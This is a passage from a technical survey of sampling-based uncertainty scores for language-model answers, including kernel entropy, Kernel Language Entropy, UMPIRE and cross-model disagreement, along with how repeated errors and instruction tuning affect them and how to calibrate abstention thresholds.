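| Eigenvalues divided by 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Von Neumann entropy, in nats | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0.59 |

Kernel entropy depends only on the length of the average vector, which is the same in both sets. Von Neumann entropy also depends on how many directions the answers occupy, which is two for the identical pairs and four for the other set. Discrete semantic entropy is 0.69 for the identical pairs. For the other set, it is 1.39 if a similarity of 1/3 counts as a different meaning and 0 if it counts as the same meaning.

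The difference should matter little for short factual answers, because two such answers rarely agree only in part. If every similarity is 0 or 1, the nonzero scaled eigenvalues are the fractions of samples in each group of matching answers, so von Neumann entropy equals discrete semantic entropy.

The difference between von Neumann entropy and kernel entropy should matter more for long answers that partly overlap. Suppose four short biographies agree on a third of their content and contradict one another on the rest. The model is unsure of more things than one that alternates between two fixed biographies, so von Neumann entropy is rightly higher. But if the four texts state the same facts in different words, and the encoder gives them low similarities, von Neumann entropy overstates the model's uncertainty. Kernel entropy is the same in all these cases.

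Squaring the kernel lets kernel entropy separate the two sets, and the result is still a valid kernel. For an RBF kernel, squaring just doubles γ. The identical pairs still score −0.33, but the other set now scores −0.11. Squaring is closely related to von Neumann entropy, because the average squared similarity over all n² entries equals the sum of the squares of the scaled eigenvalues.

### Kernel Language Entropy

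Kernel Language Entropy and predictive kernel entropy have similar names but are different quantities. Kernel Language Entropy is a von Neumann entropy and ranges from 0 to log n, while predictive kernel entropy is the negative of an average similarity. Walha and colleagues also use von Neumann entropy in Spectral Uncertainty, a score that separates two kinds of uncertainty.

Nikitin and colleagues calculate their score in four steps.

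1. An entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction gets 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum of the two is the weight of the link between the answers.
2. The weights define a graph, and the program forms its Laplacian L. This matrix has each answer's total weight on the diagonal and minus the weights everywhere else.
3. The heat kernel e^(−tL) gives new similarities. It describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in time t, so two answers can become similar through a third.
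4. The program rescales the result so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, and takes the von Neumann entropy.

The heat kernel has a large effect, as the table shows for four sets of ten answers at the default t = 0.3. For comparison, the table also lists kernel entropy computed with similarities of 1 for pairs with the same meaning, 0.5 for neutral pairs and 0 for contradictory pairs.

| Ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Kernel entropy |
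|---|---|---|---|
| All the same meaning | 0 | 0.15 | −1 |
| Every pair neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 | −0.50 |
| Two contradictory groups of five | 0.69 | 1.37 | −0.44 |
| Every pair contradictory | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

Semantic entropy gives ten neutral answers the maximum score, the same as ten contradictory ones. Kernel Language Entropy and kernel entropy both score the neutral answers slightly lower than a set split between two contradictory answers. The two scores use different formulas but rank these four cases in the same order because both use the graded verdicts.

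Nikitin and colleagues also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their score. The von Neumann entropy of a kernel equals the semantic entropy when the kernel has one block for each group of answers, scaled to that group's probability, and zeros elsewhere.

The experiments covered 12 models and five question-answering datasets, with ten answers sampled per question at temperature 1. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, judged whether a separate low-temperature answer was correct. Here are the AUROCs for the two largest models, averaged over the five datasets.

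| Score | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| p(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Kernel Language Entropy beat semantic entropy on nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset in these averages. The exception was Falcon on Natural Questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.78 and Kernel Language Entropy scored 0.76.

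### EGKE: embeddings in place of entailment

Nikitin and colleagues suggested studying kernels on embeddings, and *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* later tried one. It keeps the heat kernel (t = 0.3) and the von Neumann entropy. It changes only the graph's weights, which come from an RBF kernel on sentence embeddings instead of an entailment model.

The test used six open models with 7 billion parameters and five datasets, with 400 questions from each. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.793 for EGKE, 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.766 for Kernel Language Entropy. EGKE scored higher than Kernel Language Entropy in 24 of the 30. The largest gap between these two was on SQuAD, where EGKE averaged 0.75 and Kernel Language Entropy 0.67.

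The tie with semantic entropy depends on the narrow kernel width that the paper chose from these same results. At the next width, σ = 0.2, the average falls to 0.769. So an embedding map can replace the entailment model, but a user who sets the width without labelled questions might do noticeably worse than semantic entropy.

### When graded similarities help

Results differ on whether Kernel Language Entropy is better than semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues found that it was clearly better, but it scored 0.026 lower in EGKE's test. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two were level on two models and that Kernel Language Entropy was 0.01 to 0.03 lower on the other four. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* ranked 11 scores by how often each beat the others. Allowing for chance, Kernel Language Entropy ranked between first and third, SNNE ranked sixth,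 and semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh.

Answer length may explain part of the disagreement, because short answers leave little partial similarity for a graded score to use. The ranking study asked models for "a single brief but complete sentence", following Nikitin and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to answer "as briefly as possible" and gave five examples, and Llama 3.1's answers averaged 4.1 words.

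Two ways of counting meanings show the same pattern. One is the plain number of groups, and the other is a graded count computed from the eigenvalues of a differently scaled Laplacian. The graded count equals the average of 1/sᵢ if the similarities form a kernel and every answer has similarity 1 with itself. With full-sentence answers, the graded count ranked between first and third and the plain count between seventh and eleventh. With brief answers, the plain count did as well as the graded count or slightly better. Answer length may not fully explain this difference, because the two studies also marked answers differently, one with a language model and the other by word overlap.

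None of these comparisons included predictive kernel entropy. Since it also uses graded similarities, it will probably improve most on semantic entropy for answers of a sentence or more, if the embedding map can handle the extra variation in wording.

### UMPIRE: a determinant and a probability term

The UMPIRE score of Lau and colleagues uses the model's own internal vectors as embeddings. With these scaled to length 1, let K be the table of their inner products and pᵢ the model's probability for answer i. The score is

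(1/(2n)) log det(K + εI) + (α/n) Σ(1 − pᵢ).

The determinant of K is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, so it grows as the answers spread out. It is 0 whenever two answers have the same vector, so the formula adds a small constant ε to the diagonal. The constant α balances the two terms, and Lau and colleagues set it from their typical sizes on unlabelled questions.

For short answers, the determinant behaves much like a count of distinct answers. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the value Lau and colleagues used for EigenScore (a related score without the probability term), replacing one of ten identical answers with a completely different one raises the logarithm of the determinant by 18.3. Changing the split between these two answers from nine and one to five and five raises it by only another 1.0.

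UMPIRE's probability term, which estimates exact-match kernel entropy plus 1, makes up for this. Its expected value in these three cases is 0, 0.18 and 0.50. It is also less noisy than the pairwise estimate, which counts matches. For ten answers from the 90/10 model, its standard deviation is 0.076, half the pairwise estimate's 0.15. For a 50/50 model, its standard deviation is 0 because every answer has the same probability.

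Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on questions about images, recordings and videos, with 50 short answers per question. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference exactly. UMPIRE's average AUROC over eight datasets was 0.818, compared with 0.807 for EigenScore and 0.787 for semantic entropy.

The determinant alone averaged 0.797, the probability term alone 0.813 and the full score 0.812. Adding the determinant therefore did not improve the ranking over the probability term, which is a form of kernel entropy. It did make the relationship between the score and the error rate more linear. Over groups of questions with similar scores, the correlation between the two rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

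Embeddings alone can miss a model's uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to count objects in a picture gave answers such as 6, 7 and 8. The answers' embeddings were close together, so the determinant was small, but the model had divided its probability among the answers, so the probability term was high. A kernel on embeddings would be prone to the same error.

The probability term works best for short answers. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so 1 − pᵢ is close to 1 for every question. For long answers, Lau and colleagues recommend replacing pᵢ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but with this change the term is no longer a kernel entropy.

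UMPIRE also did well in the earlier test on generated images and audio. Lau and colleagues left semantic entropy out of that test because it works only on text.

### What each score needs

| Score | Needs, besides the sampled outputs |
|---|---|
| Predictive kernel entropy | An embedding map, or a kernel that works on the raw outputs |
| Lexical similarity | Nothing |
| SNNE | Nothing with RougeL; otherwise an embedding map or entailment model |
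| Degree score | An entailment model |
| Semantic entropy | An entailment model, plus probabilities in the original version |
| Kernel Language Entropy | An entailment model |
| EGKE | An embedding map |
| UMPIRE | The model's internal vectors and probabilities |

An entailment model must run on every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 90 runs for ten answers and 2,450 for fifty. In an efficiency test by Lau and colleagues with fifty answers, scores that rely on external models added up to about 9 seconds per question to the time needed to generate the answers, while UMPIRE added less than a thousandth of a second.

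If a model is closed, a user can feed its answers to an open model and use the open model's vectors and probabilities instead. Lau and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses by scoring one open model's answers with six others. The AUROC of the determinant term stayed between 0.859 and 0.863, compared with 0.863 for the model's own vectors. The AUROC of the probability term fell from 0.876 to as little as 0.724. Another model's vectors were therefore an adequate substitute, but its probabilities often were not. This favours scores like predictive kernel entropy when the model's internals are unavailable.

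## Confident errors and the separation of two kinds of uncertainty

Predictive kernel entropy misses an error that a model repeats in every sample. How serious this is depends on how often models repeat their errors. Comparing answers from several models can reveal some repeated errors, but only if the models make different errors.

### How often models repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if every sampled answer repeats it. They took 15 samples per question and used an entailment model to check whether they all meant the same as the answer under test. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

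The sampling temperature was only 0.5, so some of these errors would probably show some spread at a higher temperature.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy could distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The second result nearly follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. If every wrong answer has the minimum entropy, a right answer's entropy can only be equal or higher, so the AUROC can't be above 0.5. The same holds for predictive kernel entropy.

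A score's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 for errors that vary and 0.45 for repeated ones. If 10% of errors are repeated, the overall AUROC is 0.86. If half are repeated, it is 0.68. Sampling-based scores therefore become less useful when a model improves mainly by eliminating the errors that vary.

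Models also repeat errors at a temperature of 1. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 students, who sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the runs, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. Agreement of 80% means an exact-match kernel entropy of −0.64 or lower, so any threshold above that would miss all these errors. GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of runs, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the questions were hard for them, so these error rates shouldn't carry over directly to stronger models or easier questions.

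### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning often includes training a base model, which only continues text, to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. There is fairly good evidence that this training can make sampled answers more alike, but the size of the effect varies enormously.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) took ten samples per question and counted how often all ten fell into a single group. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned one. The rate was only 5.5% for a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu-3, so the training recipe seems to matter a lot. In one sequence of models built on Mistral, the rate rose from 0.0% for the base model to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains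 a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Liu grouped answers by shared pairs of words. Base models tend to phrase their answers less uniformly, so this method probably exaggerates how much tuning changes the answers' meaning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all the answers fell into a single group for 40% of questions when Liu compared words and for 79% when Liu compared embeddings.

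A model that knows more should give the same answer more often, so more agreement among its answers is a problem only if it exceeds the model's accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, their confidence was close to their accuracy. Tuned models were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained only on example answers were better calibrated.

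Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model gives its main answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would reduce its training loss, so ordinary training should correct the mismatch if the correction is easy to learn. Training on ratings or preferences does not push the model to make this correction.

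Overconfidence makes the ranking of questions by uncertainty harder to see in a small sample, even if it leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose tuning raises the probability of the main answer from 0.6 to 0.95 on hard questions and from 0.9 to 0.999 on easy ones. The true kernel entropy is still higher for the hard questions. But ten samples now all agree on 60% of the hard questions and 99% of the easy ones, so most comparisons between a hard question and an easy one are ties.

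### Pooling the answers of several models

If one model always answers 1431 and another always answers 1432, at least one of them is wrong, although neither shows any spread. Pooling their answers reveals the conflict. For M models with output distributions P₁ to P_M, let P̄ be the distribution of an answer from a model picked at random, and let V be the average squared distance from each model's average vector to the mean of all M vectors. Expanding the squares shows, as before, that V is the pooled entropy H(P̄) minus the models' average entropy, so

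H(P̄) = average of H(Pₘ) + V.

The entropy of the pooled outputs equals the average entropy within the models plus the distributional variance between them. The table shows this sum for two models with the exact-match kernel.

| Answers | Average within models | Variance | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always 1431 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| One always 1431, the other always 1432 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both choose evenly between 1431 and 1432 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

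The pooled entropy is the same in the last two rows, so only the split between the two terms shows whether the models disagree or are each uncertain.

To estimate these terms, let W be the average similarity of two answers from the same model and B the average similarity of two answers from different models. Then V = (1 − 1/M)(W − B). Gruber and Buettner omit the factor (1 − 1/M) and use W − B, because they estimate the variance over all possible training runs, not just the M models at hand. In the second row of the table, W − B is 1 and V is 0.5.

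Putting five answers from each of the two models into the single-model formula biases the estimate. Of the 45 pairs, 20 match, so the formula gives −0.44 instead of −0.5. The ten answers aren't independent draws from P̄, because each model supplies exactly five. Calculating W and B separately and then combining them avoids the bias.

### Disagreement between models of different families

Instead of training several copies of a language model, a user can compare models that different developers have already trained. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do this using only the generated text. They start with a reference model, whose answers the user wants to check, and a comparison set of similar models. Let w be the average similarity among the reference model's own answers, and c the average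 similarity between its answers and those of the comparison set. Their three scores are

- aleatoric uncertainty, 1 − w
- epistemic uncertainty, w − c
- total uncertainty, 1 − c.

The aleatoric score is predictive kernel entropy plus 1, except that the formula for w includes self-pairs. w cancels out of the total, which depends only on how much the reference model's answers differ from those of the comparison set. A model that repeats an answer not found among the comparison set's therefore gets a high total.

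Averaging w − c over all the models, with each in turn as the reference, gives the distributional variance. The average is W − B if the comparison set excludes the reference model, and exactly V if the set includes it.

For a single reference model, though, w − c isn't a variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the reference model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, while all the others always answer A. With exact matches, w is 0.52 and c is 0.60, so the epistemic uncertainty is −0.08. If the reference model is split 50/50, w and c are both 0.5 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0, although the models differ. Hamidieh and colleagues write at one point that it is zero only if the average vectors match. That is true only when the two vectors have the same length, a condition their formal result includes.

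The experiments covered five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven question-answering datasets, the maths problems of GSM8K, German-to-English translation (WMT16) and summaries of news articles (XSum), with 100 prompts from each. Similarity between answers was the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, and a larger Llama model judged correctness. The aleatoric score used ten answers from one model and the total score used two from each of the five, which kept the sampling budget equal. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five reference models, with the range of wrong answers per model.

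| Task | Aleatoric | Total | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| WMT16 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| XSum | 0.60 | 0.71 | 52–88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 | 40–63 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| AmbigQA | 0.72 | 0.75 | 38–58 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| QASPER | 0.61 | 0.64 | 55–70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

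The total score did better than the aleatoric score on every task, averaging 0.73 against 0.65 over the ten. The large gains on CoQA and WMT16 are less reliable, because each model made fewer than ten errors there. The gain on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, is much better supported.

The extra models seem to supply information that more samples can't. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 higher than 20 answers from the reference model alone. But the totals in that test are up to 0.11 higher than those in the main results for the same dataset and models, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear. The temperature of 0.7 probably also limited the aleatoric score's performance, since lower temperatures reduce the spread of a model's sampled answers.

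Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The wrong answers in this group are the confident errors that predictive kernel entropy misses. On SimpleQA, the method also raised the AUROC for two stronger models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The benefit for a system that declines to answer its most uncertain questions was smaller. When it answered the 80% of questions with the lowest scores, the total gave higher accuracy than the aleatoric score on eight of the ten tasks, but usually by only about one percentage point. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, from 66.2% to 69.2%. When it answered 90% of questions, the total was better on only four tasks. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error rate was lower with the total than with the aleatoric score on every task,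 at 21% compared with 30% on HotpotQA and 21% compared with 25% on TriviaQA.

### Where comparing models helps little

Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. If only the reference model answers correctly, the other models' wrong answers make its answer look uncertain. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and its AUROC was 0.73 with the aleatoric score but 0.63 with the total score. On Natural Questions, its AUROC dropped from 0.81 to 0.71.

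Hamidieh and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of questions that the models answered correctly. Across tasks, this overlap correlated with the AUROC of the epistemic score at 0.72. The score worked best when the models mostly got the same questions right and made different errors on the others. It worked poorly when the models got different questions right, or when a question had many good answers. On XSum, a summarization task where two good summaries of an article may have little in common, the epistemic score alone was close to chance.

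Comparing models also fails when they all repeat the same wrong answer. In that case, w and c are both 1, and all three scores are 0. The error is then all bias in the bias-variance decomposition, and it can be detected only by checking the outputs against the right answer.

Different language models often make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote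 of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Comparing answers with a second model probably works better on open-ended questions, because there are many more ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60%, since it also counts questions that the larger model got right. Still, a second model could have exposed most of these errors if a user had been willing to check every disagreement.

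Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For example, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. In one test that read the models' judgements from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, and the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the activations, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within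 them (8.4%). A more accurate second model may therefore be more useful than one that differs more from the first.

### Clarifying the question

Spread can also come from an ambiguous question. A model asked "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" may name the New York Yankees in some samples and the player Yogi Berra in others, and both answers are right. Walha and colleagues' method, Spectral Uncertainty, is designed to separate this kind of spread from spread caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. It does this by clarifying the question, as S-QUBED does for videos.

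1. A language model writes up to ten clarified versions of the question, such as "Which team has won the most World Series?" and "Which player has won the most World Series?"
2. The model under test answers each version ten times.
3. An embedding map and an RBF kernel give the similarity of every pair of answers.
4. The program calculates the von Neumann entropy of each version's answers and of all the answers together.

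The average entropy within versions is the epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty, and the difference between the two is the aleatoric uncertainty. If the model always answers "the Yankees" to one version and "Yogi Berra" to the other, and the kernel gives the two answers a similarity of 0, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.69.

Walha and colleagues prove that a split of this form works for any concave measure of entropy, meaning one for which the entropy of pooled distributions is never less than their average entropy. Kernel entropy is concave, so it can replace von Neumann entropy in the split. The difference between the pooled and average entropies is then the distributional variance between the versions, which is the same identity as for pooled models. In the baseball example, the average entropy within versions would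 be −1, the variance 0.5 and the pooled entropy −0.5.

One experiment tested whether each score could pick out ambiguous questions. It used two datasets: AmbigQA, which contains real questions that people have marked as ambiguous or clear, and AmbigInst, which contains synthetic instructions, such as a request to sort a list that doesn't specify the order. The models tested were Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o wrote the clarifications. Input Clarification Ensembling, an earlier method, also uses clarifications, but it sorts answers into groups and computes the Shannon entropy. The table gives AUROCs for detecting ambiguity.

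| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Predictive kernel entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Input Clarification Ensembling | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spectral Uncertainty, aleatoric | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On AmbigQA, predictive kernel entropy was no better than chance. This makes sense, because a high value can come from an ambiguous question or from a clear one that the model can't answer. It did much better on AmbigInst, where the tasks depend less on factual knowledge.

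Spectral Uncertainty used 57 answers per question on average, and the single-question scores used ten. When predictive kernel entropy also used 57 answers, its AUROC for Phi-4 on AmbigQA rose from 0.48 to 0.56, still far below Spectral Uncertainty's 0.69. So the clarifications help by more than just adding answers. Spectral Uncertainty is also slower, taking 32 seconds per question, compared with 12 seconds for predictive kernel entropy with 57 answers and 2.5 seconds with ten.

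In tests on three sizes of Qwen-3, the advantage over Input Clarification Ensembling was 0.04 to 0.07 on AmbigInst. On AmbigQA, it was 0.01 and 0.04 for the two smaller models and close to zero for the largest.

A second experiment used the total uncertainty to predict wrong answers, with 300 questions from each of two datasets.

| Score | TriviaQA, Phi-4 | TriviaQA, Llama 4 | Natural Questions, Phi-4 | Natural Questions, Llama 4 |
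|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Predictive kernel entropy | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Input Clarification Ensembling | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Spectral Uncertainty, total | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Predictive kernel entropy was slightly ahead of semantic entropy in all four columns, which matches the results on the much older OPT models. The leads of 0.003 to 0.022 are too small to mean much with 300 questions. The prompt also told the models to guess at random if they didn't know the answer. That makes their answers to those questions more varied, so all of these scores probably look better than they would in ordinary use.

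The "clarifications" in this experiment were five rewordings of the original question that kept its meaning. The total therefore includes the model's sensitivity to wording, and it uses about five times as many answers as the single-question scores. Much of the total's lead seems to come from these two differences rather than from von Neumann entropy, because Input Clarification Ensembling shares them and performs almost as well in every column.

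If a model gives the same wrong answer to every clarified version of a question, all three parts of Spectral Uncertainty are 0, so clarifying the question doesn't expose the error.

### Why the two papers use opposite labels

Hamidieh and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the spread within one model's answers, but Walha and colleagues use "epistemic" for the spread that remains within one model's answers after clarification.

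| | What defines the groups | Spread within groups | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Models | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Walha and colleagues | Clarified questions | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

The mathematics divides total uncertainty into a part within groups and a part between groups, but the meaning of each part depends on what varies between the groups. If the groups are different models answering the same question, the between-group part reflects uncertainty about which model to trust. The within-group part is the randomness in a single model's predictions, which is aleatoric to someone who has settled on that model. If the groups are different clarifications of a question, all answered by the same model, the between-group part reflects the question's ambiguity. If each clarified question has a single right answer, the within-group part must come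 from the model, so it makes sense to call it epistemic.

Each interpretation relies on an assumption that can fail. When a model lacks a fact and guesses, its answers vary widely, and Hamidieh and colleagues would count this spread as aleatoric even though a better model would remove it. Walha and colleagues would count the spread in a model's predictions of a die roll as epistemic, even though no clarification can make the roll predictable. When the "clarifications" only reword the question, differences between the resulting answers show that the model is sensitive to wording, a fault in the model that their method labels aleatoric.

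A user with enough compute could vary both the model and the question. Applying the pooled-entropy identity twice splits the total entropy into the average entropy for one model and one clarified question, the variance between clarifications, and the variance between models. Suppose two models each answer both versions of the baseball question consistently, agreeing on the team but naming different players. With exact matches, the average entropy is −1, each model's variance between clarifications is 0.5, and the variance between models is 0.125, so the pooled entropy is −0.375. The 0.5 comes from the ambiguous question, and the 0.125 comes from the models' disagreement about the player, which means at least one of them is wrong.

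## Turning the score into a flag

To act on predictive kernel entropy, a user has to choose a threshold. The system shows its answers to questions that score at or below the threshold, and withholds the others or sends them to a person for review. *Coverage* is the share of questions whose answers the system shows, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Choosing a threshold requires labelled examples, which are questions like the ones people will ask, with the model's answers marked right or wrong. Here are ten, in order of kernel entropy.

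| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| −1.00 | Right |
| −0.98 | Right |
| −0.96 | Right |
| −0.91 | Wrong |
| −0.85 | Right |
| −0.80 | Right |
| −0.62 | Wrong |
| −0.55 | Right |
| −0.40 | Wrong |
| −0.21 | Wrong |

Without a threshold, the error rate is 40%. A threshold of −0.70 lets six answers through, one of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and the error rate is 17%. At −0.50, coverage is 80% and the error rate is 25%. Someone who tolerates one error in five would choose −0.70. The wrong answer at −0.91, which the model repeated in most of its samples, gets through at both thresholds.

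### How many labelled examples

Ten examples are far too few to set a threshold. A threshold of −0.95 lets through three answers, all correct, but a system with a true error rate of 63% would still get three answers in a row right about 5% of the time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) replaces the observed error rate at each candidate threshold with an upper confidence bound, then picks the highest threshold whose bound is within the tolerated rate. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5% and the exact 95% upper bound is 8.3%.

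Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks safe by luck. The method therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of candidate thresholds, which the user must choose before looking at the labels. With 20 candidates, the bound in the example rises to 11%, so a user who tolerates 10% needs more labels or a lower threshold. The paper's pseudocode omits both precautions, so it's safer to implement the version in the theorem.

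The error rate doesn't rise steadily with the threshold. In the example, it is 25% with four answers, 17% with six, 29% with seven and 25% with eight. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where an earlier method, which takes the highest threshold that passes its test, exceeds the target error rate on new data. The paper's alternative starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and raises it by only a limited number of observed scores. This cautious approach gains little coverage when the starting threshold has little margin.

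### Why a good AUROC isn't enough

The AUROC in the example is 0.83 whichever threshold the user picks. Gruber and Buettner report AUROCs and correlations but no thresholds.

A copied threshold would rarely fit anyway. In the earlier comparison of kernel widths, a threshold of −0.70 would accept two of the three questions with γ = 1 and none with γ = 10, although the ranking is the same. The scores also change with the embedding map and the temperature, and they can change with the number of samples. For example, a model split 90/10 between two answers gives the same answer in every sample 35% of the time with ten samples, but 59% of the time with five. After changing any of these settings, the user has to choose the threshold again.

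The mix of questions affects the error rate among accepted answers, even if the settings stay the same. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20% of all answers are wrong, the error rate among accepted answers is 10%. If the questions get harder and half of all answers are wrong, that rate rises to 31%. The AUROC can be the same in both cases.

### From a score to a probability

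Kernel entropy has to be converted before it can be read as a probability, since a score of −0.80 does not mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right. Kang and colleagues describe two ways to make this conversion with labelled data. Platt calibration fits an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−a − bH)), where H is the score and the labels determine a and b. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

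To fit the steps, we list the answers in order of score, writing 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, we replace both with their average, and we repeat this until no value is lower than the one before it. The ten examples give these estimates.

| Score | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|
| −1.00 to −0.96 | 0 |
| −0.91 to −0.80 | 0.33 |
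| −0.62 to −0.55 | 0.50 |
| −0.40 to −0.21 | 1 |

The values of 0 and 1 are based on three and two answers, respectively, so a real system would need hundreds of examples. Neither method reverses the order of any two questions, so neither can fix a poor ranking. Where high entropy is associated with better outputs, as in the speech experiment, the steps have to go down instead of up.

The threshold is easier to justify when it is set on a probability of error. If showing a wrong answer is as bad as having to do five reviews, it makes sense to review every answer whose probability of error is above 0.2.

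### Moving a threshold to new questions

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tested how well thresholds carry over from one dataset to another. It compared 19 uncertainty scores on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, using 500 questions to set thresholds and 1,000 to test them. Predictive kernel entropy was not among the 19 scores. The most similar one was the degree score, computed there as 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself. Kernel Language Entropy was also tested, but its formula differs from that of predictive kernel entropy.

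For each target from 0% to 100%, they set the threshold that caught that share of wrong answers in the first dataset, then measured the share it caught in the second. The table gives the average gap between the target and the measured share for Llama on TriviaQA. Eccentricity, another score based on pairwise similarity, measures how far the answers lie from their centre.

| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
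|---|---|---|---|
| Degree score | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
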